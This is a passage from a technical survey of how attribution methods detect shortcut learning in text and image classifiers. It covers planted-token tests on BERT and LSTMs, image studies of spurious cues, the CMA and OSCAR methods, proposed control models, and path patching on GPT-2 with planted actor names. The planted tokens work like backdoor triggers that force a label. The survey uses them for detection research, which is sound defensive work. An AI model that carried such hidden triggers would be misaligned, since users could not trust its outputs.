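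Two checks show whether a model learned the rule. The model trained on the mixed data should score close to 100% on a test set where every text contains the shortcut, which would show that it applies the rule to new texts. A model trained only on the original data should score 50% on the same texts, which would show that nothing else in them predicts the label. Across nine BERT models (three datasets with three rules each), the lowest score on the first check was 99.7%, and the models trained on original data all scored 50%. On ordinary test data, the shortcut lowered BERT's accuracy by an average of only 0.2 to 0.6 points, so a developer would not have noticed it.

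In about half of these test sentences, the real sentiment matches the planted label, so a word such as "charming" might also contribute to the prediction. *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (2023), which reuses the test for a different kind of model, notes that ordinary words can come to support the label more strongly than the planted tokens as training continues. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets where the planted label always contradicted the original label. The results were very similar, so this problem probably had little effect on their comparison.

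### Precision and mean rank

They scored each attribution method in two ways. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut:

$$\text{p@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap S(x)|}{k}$$

where $D$ is the test set, $S(x)$ is the set of planted tokens in text $x$, and $k$ is the size of the shortcut (1 or 2). The mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all of the planted tokens. If "zeroa" is first and "onea" is fifth, the precision is 0.5 and the rank is 5. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a mean rank equal to $k$.

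The mean rank is useful when a method finds only half of a shortcut. On a two-token rule, precision is 0.5 whether the method ranks the other token third or fiftieth, but no developer would look as far down as fiftieth.

### Results for BERT

The table shows precision for the main methods on BERT. The other two datasets are IMDB film reviews, which are about ten times as long as the SST-2 sentences, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

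| Dataset and shortcut | Gradient norm | Gradient, entries averaged | Integrated gradients, zero reference | Integrated gradients, mask-token reference | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
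| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

Gradient norm was the simplest method and the best. Its precision was at least 0.99 on seven of the nine tests, and its mean rank rounded to 2, the best possible value, on every two-token test. It also needs only one gradient computation per text, while the LIME results in the table used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

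LIME was nearly perfect on single tokens but often missed one token of a pair. On the token-in-context test for toxicity, its precision was 0.59 and its mean rank was 77. Testing LIME only on single tokens would not have revealed this weakness.

LIME's settings also mattered. Its precision on single tokens in the toxicity data fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when it used 100 altered copies instead of 3,000, though 1,000 copies worked almost as well as 3,000. Replacing the removed words with BERT's unknown-word token usually worked better than using the mask token. On the token-in-context test for SST-2, for example, LIME scored 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the model sees the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token.

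### Turning a gradient vector into one number

The first two columns of the table use the same gradients but differ in how they reduce each token's 768-entry gradient vector to one score. Taking the vector's length gave a precision of at least 0.87 on every test, while averaging its entries never gave more than 0.45.

To see why, suppose that a planted token has the gradient (0.9, −0.8, 0.7, −0.8) and an unimportant word has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The model is far more sensitive to the planted token, whose gradient has a length of about 1.6, compared with 0.2 for the unimportant word. But the planted token's positive and negative entries cancel out, so its average is 0, and ranking by average puts the unimportant word first, at 0.1. Adding up the absolute values of the entries also avoids this problem, and it worked as well as the length in the tests.

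Some researchers avoid the length because it has no sign. The missing sign matters little for finding shortcuts, since word-label statistics already show which label a word goes with.

Bastings and colleagues got the same token ranking from gradient norm whether they took the gradient of the probability or of the logit, because the two gradients differ only by a factor that is the same for every token in the text. With integrated gradients, that factor varies along the path from the reference input, so using probabilities changes the weight of each step. With the mask-token reference, switching from logits to probabilities lowered precision on single-token SST-2 from 0.71 to 0.48. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 barely changed the results with logits.

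### The zero reference input

Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference input had a precision of 0.29 on single-token SST-2, although Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this reference for text. It had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine tests, so averaging gradients along the path from zero was no more precise than using a single gradient at the real input.

The likely cause is layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size. BERT applies it to the embeddings before its first layer. Halving a vector before this step barely changes the result, so on the line from zero to the real input, the model's output stays almost constant except for an abrupt change next to zero. A sum over a limited number of steps misses that change. *LibraGrad* (2024), which is about image models, proves that for layer normalization alone, such a sum approaches zero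 as the small constant that prevents division by zero shrinks. If Bastings and colleagues scaled the embeddings before this step, most of their scores were the tiny amounts left after missing the change. The completeness check described earlier would detect this failure.

The planted token probably often had a large score with the wrong sign. It ranked first in 29% of the SST-2 sentences, but its mean rank was 16, so it averaged about 22 in the other 71%. The sentences have about 20 tokens, so in those cases it was usually near the bottom, where a signed method puts the tokens with the most negative scores. A random ranking would have put it near the middle on average.

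Du and colleagues, like Bihani and Rayz, look for shortcuts using integrated gradients with an all-zero reference input, so the poor results in the table cast doubt on their scores. But both groups take the length of each token's attribution vector, while Bastings and colleagues added up its entries by taking a dot product. Taking the length ignores the entries' signs and prevents them from cancelling, so it avoids the two problems that seem to have caused the poor results. Li and colleagues also take the length.

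Some evidence suggests that the length would do better. To compare the two ways of reducing the vector, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, removed tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed. For BERT on SST-2 with integrated gradients, they had to remove 38% of the tokens when using the length and 71% when using the dot product, which was worse than the 61% needed in random order. However, they used the unknown-word token as the reference input, so this doesn't show how the length performs with a zero reference.

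The result applies even less directly to the study by Du and colleagues, because they computed attributions only through the layers after BERT, starting with an LSTM. An ordinary LSTM has no layer normalization, and integrated gradients with a zero reference worked much better on the LSTM that Bastings and colleagues tested. The planted-shortcut test would be easy to repeat with the exact settings of either study.

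### A different ranking for the LSTM

Bastings and colleagues ran the same nine tests on a bidirectional LSTM, and the ranking of methods changed completely.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, single token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
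| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

Gradient norm was the best method for BERT, but on the LSTM it usually found only one token of a pair. On the ordered pairs in IMDB, finding both tokens meant checking an average of 50. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision was only 0.35 on one of the two-token tests.

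Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, but they did not test this explanation. A method that works on one architecture may fail on another, so developers of a new kind of model would need to repeat the planted-shortcut test. Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient norm only for finding simple word patterns in BERT classifiers that read a single text, which excludes the premise-hypothesis pairs of natural language inference.

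### "Dragon" and "lizard"

An earlier test with planted words had much worse results. In the first version of their study of training-feature attribution, Pezeshkpour and colleagues added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the SST training examples. Plain gradients ranked the planted word first in only 12.1% of cases and integrated gradients in 13.5%. Their own method succeeded in up to 99% of cases, depending on the variant.

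Bastings and colleagues attribute the low figures to averaging gradient entries. This is probably part of the explanation, but averaging still gave a precision of 0.41, about three times as high, in their single-token test on SST-2.

The design of the earlier test may explain the rest. "Dragon" appeared only in reviews that really were positive, so a model could label them correctly from words such as "wonderful" and ignore "dragon". Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not check whether the model relied on the planted words. If it mostly ignored them, attribution scores that ranked them low were faithful, and the test wrongly counted those scores as failures. The requirement of near-perfect accuracy on texts where the planted token overrides the sentiment is meant to prevent this.

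### How far the results apply

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still treats the planted-shortcut test as important because, unlike human annotations, it provides a controlled ground truth. But the planted shortcuts were easier to find than most real ones.

A made-up token such as "zeroa" has no prior meaning, so the model learns its embedding entirely from the task. In the planted examples, the rule always determines the label. A name such as "Spielberg" already has a meaning from pretraining, appears with both labels, and occurs in sentences with other words that are real evidence for the label. The model may therefore rely on the name only slightly, and in only some reviews. A method that finds "zeroa" may still miss such a shortcut, though one that fails on "zeroa" is unlikely to find it. Eshuijs and colleagues later planted actors' names,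 which are closer to natural shortcuts.

Each result also comes from a single training run, so differences of a few hundredths between methods may be noise. However, gradient norm scored higher than integrated gradients in nearly all of the nine separately trained BERT models. The tests covered only English texts with two labels. They did not include shortcuts such as word overlap or syntax, and Bastings and colleagues say the test should be repeated for those.

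The biggest difference from real use is that the researchers knew which tokens to look for. They could choose test texts that all contained the shortcut and then look up its rank. A developer with an unfamiliar model gets a ranked list of words for each text and has to notice that one of them is suspicious.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), though only with image models. They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added one of three cues to every image of a particular class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

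To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that the model had not assigned to that class and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

When the image contained the tag, the attribution methods mostly highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the attribution map and an ideal map marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical and two random images score far below 0.1. The methods did poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. They also often highlighted the tag in models that did not use it.

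To imitate a developer who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from spurious and normal models on images without it. They conclude that these maps would not reveal the problem, but their figures give this only weak support. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was 0.35 to 0.39, which is low by their own standard, so the maps from the two models did differ. However, a developer rarely has a normal model for comparison, and even a visible difference would not identify a tag that is not in the image. Likewise, an attribution method for text can highlight "Spielberg" only in reviews that contain the name.

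The stronger evidence is a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They saw predictions from a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations, and rated whether they would recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some learned beforehand that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. The table shows the median ratings for the spurious model.

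| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the spurious model, and it did so only with a warning.

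Unwarned participants who saw attribution maps gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 and the normal model a 4, so the maps made them more doubtful of the spurious model but didn't convince them that it was faulty. Those who saw influential training images gave both models a 3, so these explanations only made them more sceptical in general. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more optimistic reply, proposing another way to measure the same ability and arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

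Unknown shortcuts may be easier to find in text than in images, because a word is easier to recognise and name than a faint visual pattern. In the small study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues described earlier, students using integrated gradients found almost a third of the planted shortcuts without knowing which words to look for. But they did know that some words were misleading, so they were closer to the warned group. Word-label statistics can partly replace the warning, because a developer can use them to list suspicious words, and the texts that contain them, before looking at any attributions.

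### Attributions from identically trained models

A developer who finds a shortcut in one model may also want to know whether retraining would give the same result. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of text classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers after the pretrained encoder. They used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller, distilled version of each on four datasets. The two models in a pair predicted the same label for 88% to 98% of the test texts.

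For texts with the same prediction, they took each model's top quarter of tokens and computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. Both models predicted "positive" for one film-review sentence, but their top six tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common. The first model's other tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", and the second model's included "heart" and "suspense". The two sets contained ten distinct tokens, so the similarity was 2/10, or 0.2.

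Most cases were less extreme. The average similarity was 0.68 for gradient norm and 0.56 for integrated gradients, so the two models shared roughly 81% and 72% of their top tokens, respectively. Random sets would have a similarity of about 0.14.

Zafar and colleagues interpret these differences as a lack of robustness in the attribution methods. But two models can predict the same labels for different reasons. If a review contains both "moving" and "terrific", one model may rely more on the first word and the other on the second, and faithful scores should then differ. Zafar and colleagues mention this kind of redundancy between words as a possible cause. The argument is stronger for gradient methods, because two models that gave the same output for every possible input would have the same gradients. A difference in gradients shows that the models respond differently to changes in the text.

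A second comparison looks worse for gradient norm. Zafar and colleagues compared a trained model with a supposedly untrained one that had random layers after the encoder. The encoder itself was still the trained one, so most of the network was the same. The modified model was mostly useless at the task, yet its top tokens under gradient norm had a similarity of 0.69 with those of the trained model, about the same as between two trained models. For KernelSHAP, a method that removes many different combinations of words, the similarity fell from 0.65 between two trained models to 0.29. These results suggest that gradient norm depends heavily on the encoder and may reveal little about what the final layers learned. They do not contradict the planted-shortcut results, where the training data had to teach BERT what the new tokens meant.

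Later work found similar variation. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) reports that equally accurate copies of CamemBERT, a French variant of BERT, can have different explanations for the same prediction on news texts. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) extends the comparison to 200 copies per dataset. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the order of importance was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs across five training runs of DistilBERT on SST-2. The paper describes this figure, which is based on attention weights, as preliminary.

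Because of this variation, a high attribution score for "Spielberg" in one model is weak evidence about another model trained on the same reviews. Training several copies and comparing the word's rank in each would show whether the dataset regularly produces the shortcut or one copy happened to learn it.

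## Comparing attributions with a reference group or model

A high attribution score for a suspicious feature is hard to interpret without knowing what score the feature would get in a model that ignores it. Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps with an ideal map that marked only a tag planted in the images. For dog photographs, the similarity of the plain gradient maps to the ideal map was 0.71 in a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 in a model that did not. For hand X-rays, the similarity was higher in the model that relied on the tag, as expected, but the gap was small (0.65 versus 0.56).

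Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) compares a prediction with other predictions by the same model, and OSCAR compares a model with two others. Both of these recent methods involve images, but researchers could make the same kinds of comparisons with word scores.

### Comparing a prediction with other predictions

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang et al., 2026) introduces CMA, a method for classifiers that take both an image and a text, such as a chest X-ray and its report. CMA estimates how much the image and the text each contributed to a prediction, and flags predictions where the balance is unusual for that classifier.

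CMA first looks for small edits that change the predicted label. One generative model proposes changes to the image, another proposes changes to the text, and CMA keeps the edited pairs that the classifier labels differently from the original. This step requires the classifier's label probabilities but not its gradients. CMA then runs the classifier on all four combinations of the original and edited images and texts, and scores each by the log-odds of the original prediction, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the originally predicted label. The score is positive when $p$ is above one half.

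Suppose a classifier calls an X-ray "abnormal" because of a hospital's marker in the image. Made-up scores might look like this:

| Image | Report | Log-odds of "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4.0 |
| Original | Edited | 3.5 |
| Edited | Original | −2.0 |
| Edited | Edited | −3.0 |

With $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the four scores from top to bottom, the three contributions are

$$\text{image} = b - d, \qquad \text{text} = c - d, \qquad \text{interaction} = a - b - c + d$$

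Restoring the original image raises the score by 6.5, and restoring the report raises it by 1.0. Restoring both raises it by 7.0, which is 0.5 less than the sum of the two, so the interaction is −0.5, meaning that the image and the report partly duplicate each other. As shares of the sum of absolute values, the contributions are about 81% image, 13% text and 6% interaction. If the search finds several suitable edits, CMA averages the scores over them.

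An X-ray can be decisive, so an image share of 81% is not suspicious in itself. CMA therefore computes the three signed contributions for a reference population of other inputs and uses their means and standard deviations to standardise every profile. If image contributions in the reference population average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, an image contribution of 6.5 is five standard deviations above the mean. CMA measures how unusual a prediction is by the distance from its standardised profile to its 25th-nearest neighbour in the reference population. It then ranks this distance against the same distances within the reference population and flags the prediction if it ranks in, for example, the most unusual 10%.

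Hasić and colleagues tested this on two datasets with planted shortcuts. The first pairs coloured handwritten digits from MNIST with short text records. A 3×3-pixel marker in the corner indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and a "Site:" line in the text indicated the correct digit in another 2%. The second, OpenI, pairs X-rays with reports, labelled normal or abnormal. A hospital marker in the image indicated "abnormal" in 6% of 2,182 studies. The classifiers used Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images, with a small network on top. When the shortcut contradicted the other evidence, they followed the corner marker 83% of the time, the site line 77% and the hospital marker 97%. Hasić and colleagues kept only the inputs where the classifier followed the shortcut over the other evidence.

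| Dataset and shortcut | Image share | Text share | Flagged at 0.10 | Flagged at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 39.6% | 41.2% | 0% | 4.4% |
| MNIST, image | 74.9% | 15.2% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, text | 8.0% | 72.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| OpenI, none | 18.8% | 71.7% | 0% | 6.7% |
| OpenI, image | 77.7% | 15.7% | 100% | 100% |

At the 0.10 threshold, CMA flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. At 0.20, it flagged 81.0% of the text shortcuts, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% on MNIST and 6.7% on OpenI.

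These rates come from only 15 shortcut-free inputs for MNIST and 10 for OpenI. The percentages average three runs on the same inputs, so 4.4% is 2 flags in 45 and 6.7% is 2 in 30. With no false alarms in 15 inputs, the true rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence, and with none in 10 inputs it could be as high as 26%. The thresholds don't guarantee a false-alarm rate either, because Hasić and colleagues used the same reference inputs to standardise the profiles and to calibrate the ranks.

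They also ran other attribution methods through the same reference comparison. InterSHAP likewise separates the effects of two modalities from the effect of their interaction, but it replaces a whole modality instead of searching for an edit. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) adapts it to cancer survival prediction, using the dataset's average embedding as the replacement. EAGLE, which Chen, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025), searches for image regions that are sufficient and necessary for an answer. It then adds them back one by one, and if the answer's probability barely changes, it attributes the answer mainly to language.

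CMA separated shortcut-driven predictions from shortcut-free ones with an AUC of 0.987 on MNIST and 1.000 on OpenI. InterSHAP's AUCs were 0.985 and 1.000, and EAGLE's were 0.808 and 0.995. InterSHAP did about as well as CMA without searching for edits, so the search added almost nothing to detection. But comparing with a reference population cannot make up for poor attributions. MM-SHAP, which adds up the scores of words and image regions, had AUCs of 0.438 and 0.360, worse than guessing.

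The edits were more useful for locating the shortcut. The overlap between the edited region and the planted image marker was 0.97 on MNIST and 0.84 on OpenI, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.11 and 0.07 for EAGLE. Both methods located the site line perfectly. InterSHAP does not give a location. The edits take 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU.

Comparing predictions with each other works only if the shortcut is rare. Each reference population had four examples of each shortcut, too few to fill a prediction's 25 nearest neighbours. If half the reference inputs relied on the shortcut, as could happen with negation in natural language inference, shortcut-driven profiles would look normal. A shortcut in the modality that usually dominates could also be hard to detect. Text already dominates on OpenI, and Hasić and colleagues did not plant a text shortcut in that dataset.

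### Comparing a model with other models

A reference model can reveal a shortcut that affects most predictions, provided that it learned from data in which the shortcut does not work. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, use this approach to test whether an image classifier relies on cues to a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex. Their method, OSCAR, needs three models:

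- The test model is the classifier under examination, whose training data may link the label to the attribute.
- The balanced model predicts the same label, but its training data have roughly the same mix of labels for each sex.
- The attribute model predicts the person's sex from the image.

OSCAR divides every test image into the same regions, such as the squares of a grid, and averages the attribution scores within each region. It ranks the regions of each image and takes each region's median rank over all images, which gives one list of ranks per model. Ranks make models comparable even if their attribution scores have different scales.

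The pairwise correlation between the test model's list and the attribute model's list shows whether the two models rely on the same regions. They might do so for an innocent reason, for instance because both ignore the edges of the picture. The partial correlation removes whatever agreement the balanced model can explain. With $r$ for the pairwise correlations and T, A and B for the test, attribute and balanced models, it is

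$$r_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}$$

Suppose the test and attribute models have a pairwise correlation of 0.6. If their correlations with the balanced model are 0.8 and 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.09, so the balanced model accounts for nearly all of the agreement. If those correlations are instead 0.3 and 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.58, so the balanced model accounts for little of the agreement.

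Achara and colleagues created strong associations between sex and the label in three datasets. For the faces in CelebA, the test model trained on 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men, but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. The chest X-rays had the same imbalance between sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the brain scans, most of the people with Alzheimer's disease were men and most of the healthy people were women. The partial correlations were high in every case. The ranges below cover different networks and ways of dividing the image.

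| Images | Label | Attribute | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | Blond hair | Gender | 0.85–0.97 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | Pleural effusion | Sex | 0.76–0.92 |
| ADNI brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 |

A high value is little evidence of a shortcut unless the measure is low when the shortcut is weak. To check this, Achara and colleagues raised the number of examples in each rare group from 25 to 2,000, out of 10,000 training images. The test model's accuracy on its worst group rose, while the partial correlation fell to around zero on the chest X-rays and below zero on the faces. The pairwise correlation was less sensitive. It hardly changed on the X-rays, so the comparison would not have shown the difference there without the balanced model.

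Achara and colleagues interpret the negative values for faces as a sign that the gender cues are in specific places, such as the lower face. A simpler explanation may be that the two lists of ranks become more alike as the test model's training data approach the balanced model's, so the partial correlation depends on the small differences that remain. Those differences could produce a sizeable correlation of either sign, from which we could learn little about the shortcut.

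A model can encode an attribute without using it for its predictions, so finding the attribute inside the model is not enough to show reliance on it. Achara and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict gender from one test model's internal vectors for the face images. The classifier's AUC was 0.982 with the strongest association and still 0.972 with balanced data, although the test model's reliance on gender had fallen sharply.

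OSCAR also scores each region's contribution to the partial correlation. Achara and colleagues used these scores to give less weight to suspect regions at test time. For one network on CelebA, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 20.8% to 74.8%, while randomly shifted maps gave 21.1% on average. The scores therefore identified regions that affected the predictions, not just regions where attributions agreed. On the chest X-rays, however, accuracy on the worst group rose by 4.4 points for one network and fell by 1.3 for another.

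OSCAR cannot find a shortcut that nobody suspects, because someone must choose the attribute and label the images for it. The balanced model may also rely on shortcuts, so Achara and colleagues treat it only as an approximate reference. Any shortcut that both models use will cancel out in the comparison.

### A possible control for word scores

Researchers could make similar comparisons for a text encoder such as BERT. The designs below are proposals, not tested methods.

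The simplest reference is a random choice of words, which would supply the chance rate missing from the LMI-head results. A match rate well above chance would show that words with high attribution scores have high LMI more often than randomly chosen words do. It would not show that the model learned the association from the labels, because an attribution method might give high scores to common words or negations whatever the labels were. Drawing the random words from the same parts of speech as the top-ranked ones would partly address this problem.

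A control model would test more directly whether a word's high attribution comes from a link in the training data. To examine "Spielberg" in film reviews, researchers could train one set of BERT classifiers on the original reviews and another on copies with directors' names shuffled among the reviews. Shuffling breaks the link between the name and praise but leaves the rest of each review intact. The researchers would then compare the name's attribution rank in the two sets of models on the same test reviews. If "Spielberg" typically ranked second in the ordinary models and eleventh in the controls, the link in the training data would probably explain the difference. If it ranked second in both, its high rank would not be evidence that the ordinary models had learned the link.

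Researchers could also use the controls to set a false-alarm rate. They could set the cutoff at a rank that "Spielberg" reaches in only 5% of the control models' scores, and then count how often it reaches that rank in the ordinary models.

Each set would need several models, since even identically trained classifiers differ in their top words. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* reports a larger comparison on pictures of simple shapes. For each of three planted cues, 100 models relied on the cue and 100 did not. A classifier was trained on attribution maps from 70 models of each kind. Given a single map from an unseen model, it identified the model's kind 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 59% to 69%, for pictures that came from a class without the cue and did not contain it. The test reviews should therefore contain the name.

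Shuffling works for names because they are interchangeable, but shuffling "not" or "never" would change what the sentences mean. For such words, researchers would have to reweight or remove examples, which is less reliable. In SNLI, for example, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other training examples. To give the three labels equal weight among examples with "nobody", each of those 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction, and a model could memorise so few examples.

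Serrano, Dodge and Smith tried reweighting for thousands of words at once in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on three datasets and measured whether it was more accurate on texts with the label usual for a word they contained than on texts with that word and a different label. To estimate what chance would produce, they considered every way of redistributing the model's correct answers between the two groups. After reweighting, the accuracy gap was still far larger than chance would explain on SNLI and on a set of duplicate questions. On the third dataset, the evidence of bias was weak even before reweighting. For MNLI, reweighting increased the average imbalance between words and labels, so they trained no models on it.

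The remaining gap does not prove that the models still relied on single words, because examples with unusual labels may be harder or more often mislabelled, as Serrano and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that balancing single words had strengthened the links between word pairs and labels. In a random sample of SNLI word pairs, the average imbalance rose from 0.059 to 0.122. A control model trained on such data might learn the old shortcut through phrases, and comparing the ordinary model with it would then understate the ordinary model's reliance on that shortcut.

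Pretraining poses a similar problem for the shuffled names. If BERT already associates "Spielberg" with praise, the control models will start with that association too, so the comparison would measure only what the film reviews added, not the model's total reliance on the name.

A control model would not show whether a word is a shortcut either. Breaking the link between "awful" and bad reviews in its training data would also lower the word's attribution score, although "awful" is genuine evidence of a bad review. Someone would still have to judge what the word means for the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky raise a related objection to balancing datasets, which they warn may remove common sense and world knowledge along with the shortcuts.

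Finally, attribution scores can differ even when predictions don't. Ravuru and Srivastava's editing test measures predictions directly, and in an audit of 100 edited examples, 94 kept their correct label. Researchers could run a similar test on both sets of film-review models. If replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name lowered the probability of "positive" in the ordinary models but not in the controls, that would be much stronger evidence of a learned shortcut than the name's attribution rank.

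## Tracing planted actor names through attention heads

Replacing a name in a review can show that a prediction depends on it, but not which parts of the model carry the effect. In 2025, Eshuijs and colleagues traced that effect inside GPT-2, which is a decoder rather than an encoder like BERT. In a decoder, each token takes in information only from itself and the tokens before it. Developers mostly use decoders to generate text, but a decoder can also classify a review from the vector of the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text.

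GPT-2 suited the study because most earlier work on tracing computations through transformers had used decoders. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example, which followed names through GPT-2 as it completed a sentence. Because the study used GPT-2, its results may not hold for BERT.

### The planted names

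The dataset, ActorCorr, consists of film reviews in which one actor's name goes with positive reviews and another's with negative ones. The shortcut appears in about 0.3% of the training reviews, or some 72. (The paper once prints 0.03%, which would be only about seven.)

The names are more realistic than the made-up tokens in earlier tests, and rare enough that someone checking word counts might not notice them. A name that occurred once in each of 72 positive reviews and nowhere else would have about the same LMI for "positive" as a word with 55% of its 1,000 occurrences in positive reviews.

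When the name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. The model therefore used the names, but unlike the quotation mark that Du and colleagues planted in MNLI, they did not decide every prediction.

Eshuijs and colleagues also varied how often the names occurred and paired some occurrences with the opposite label. Natural shortcuts, such as "spielberg" in SST-2, usually appear with the opposite label some of the time too.

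### Path patching

Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head decides how much each token should take from every token it can see, and copies information accordingly. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. Path patching estimates how much of a cue's effect passes through a particular head. It needs two versions of a review that differ only in the actor's name, with names of the same length in tokens so that the positions line up. In its basic form, it takes three runs of the model:

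1. Run the model on the review with the shortcut name and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the review with the other name and save the outputs again.
3. Run it on the first review once more, but give one head its output from the second run. Hold the other heads at their outputs from the first run, and measure how much the label's logits change.

If the third run moves the prediction most of the way to that of the second, the head carried much of the name's effect. Researchers hold the other heads fixed because changing one head would otherwise change heads in later layers, and the measurement would mix its direct effect with theirs. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, researchers can use the same method to find the earlier parts of the model that feed those heads.

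*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that the compute needed for patching grows with the number of examples times the number of components. Testing 144 heads on 100 reviews would take 14,400 patched runs. A variant that needs less compute uses gradients to approximate the result of each patch.

In GPT-2, early layers enriched the vectors at the name's position. A few heads in late layers then read those vectors and pushed the prediction towards the label that went with the name. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision because the heads push the prediction towards a label before the model has processed the complete input. This can happen partly because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vectors at the name's position cannot contain anything from later in the review, including what the reviewer goes on to say about the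 actor.

The parts of the model that together carry out such a computation are called a circuit. To test whether they had found the right parts, Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much of the name's effect the circuit could restore by itself. Suppose that swapping the name changes the gap between the two labels' logits by 3.0, and that patching only the circuit changes it by 1.7. The circuit then restores 57% of the effect. They report figures of 57% and 69%, so the remaining 43% and 31% must come from parts of the model outside the circuit or from interactions with them.

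### Head-based Token Attribution

Path patching requires a suspected cue, because someone has to write the version of the review without it. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore turned their finding into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which scores every token by what a head takes from it. Leaving out the details of normalisation, the score of token $i$ for head $h$ is

$$\mathrm{HTA}_h(i) = a^h_{N,i}\,\big(x_i\,W^h_V W^h_O\big)\cdot\big(u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}\big)$$

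- $a^h_{N,i}$ is the attention weight that the last token, $N$, gives to token $i$ in this head.
- $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ as it enters the layer.
- $W^h_V W^h_O$ is the product of two learned matrices, which determines what the head copies from that vector.
- $u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}$ is the difference between the output weights of the two labels. The dot product with it shows how far the copied information moves the prediction towards "positive".

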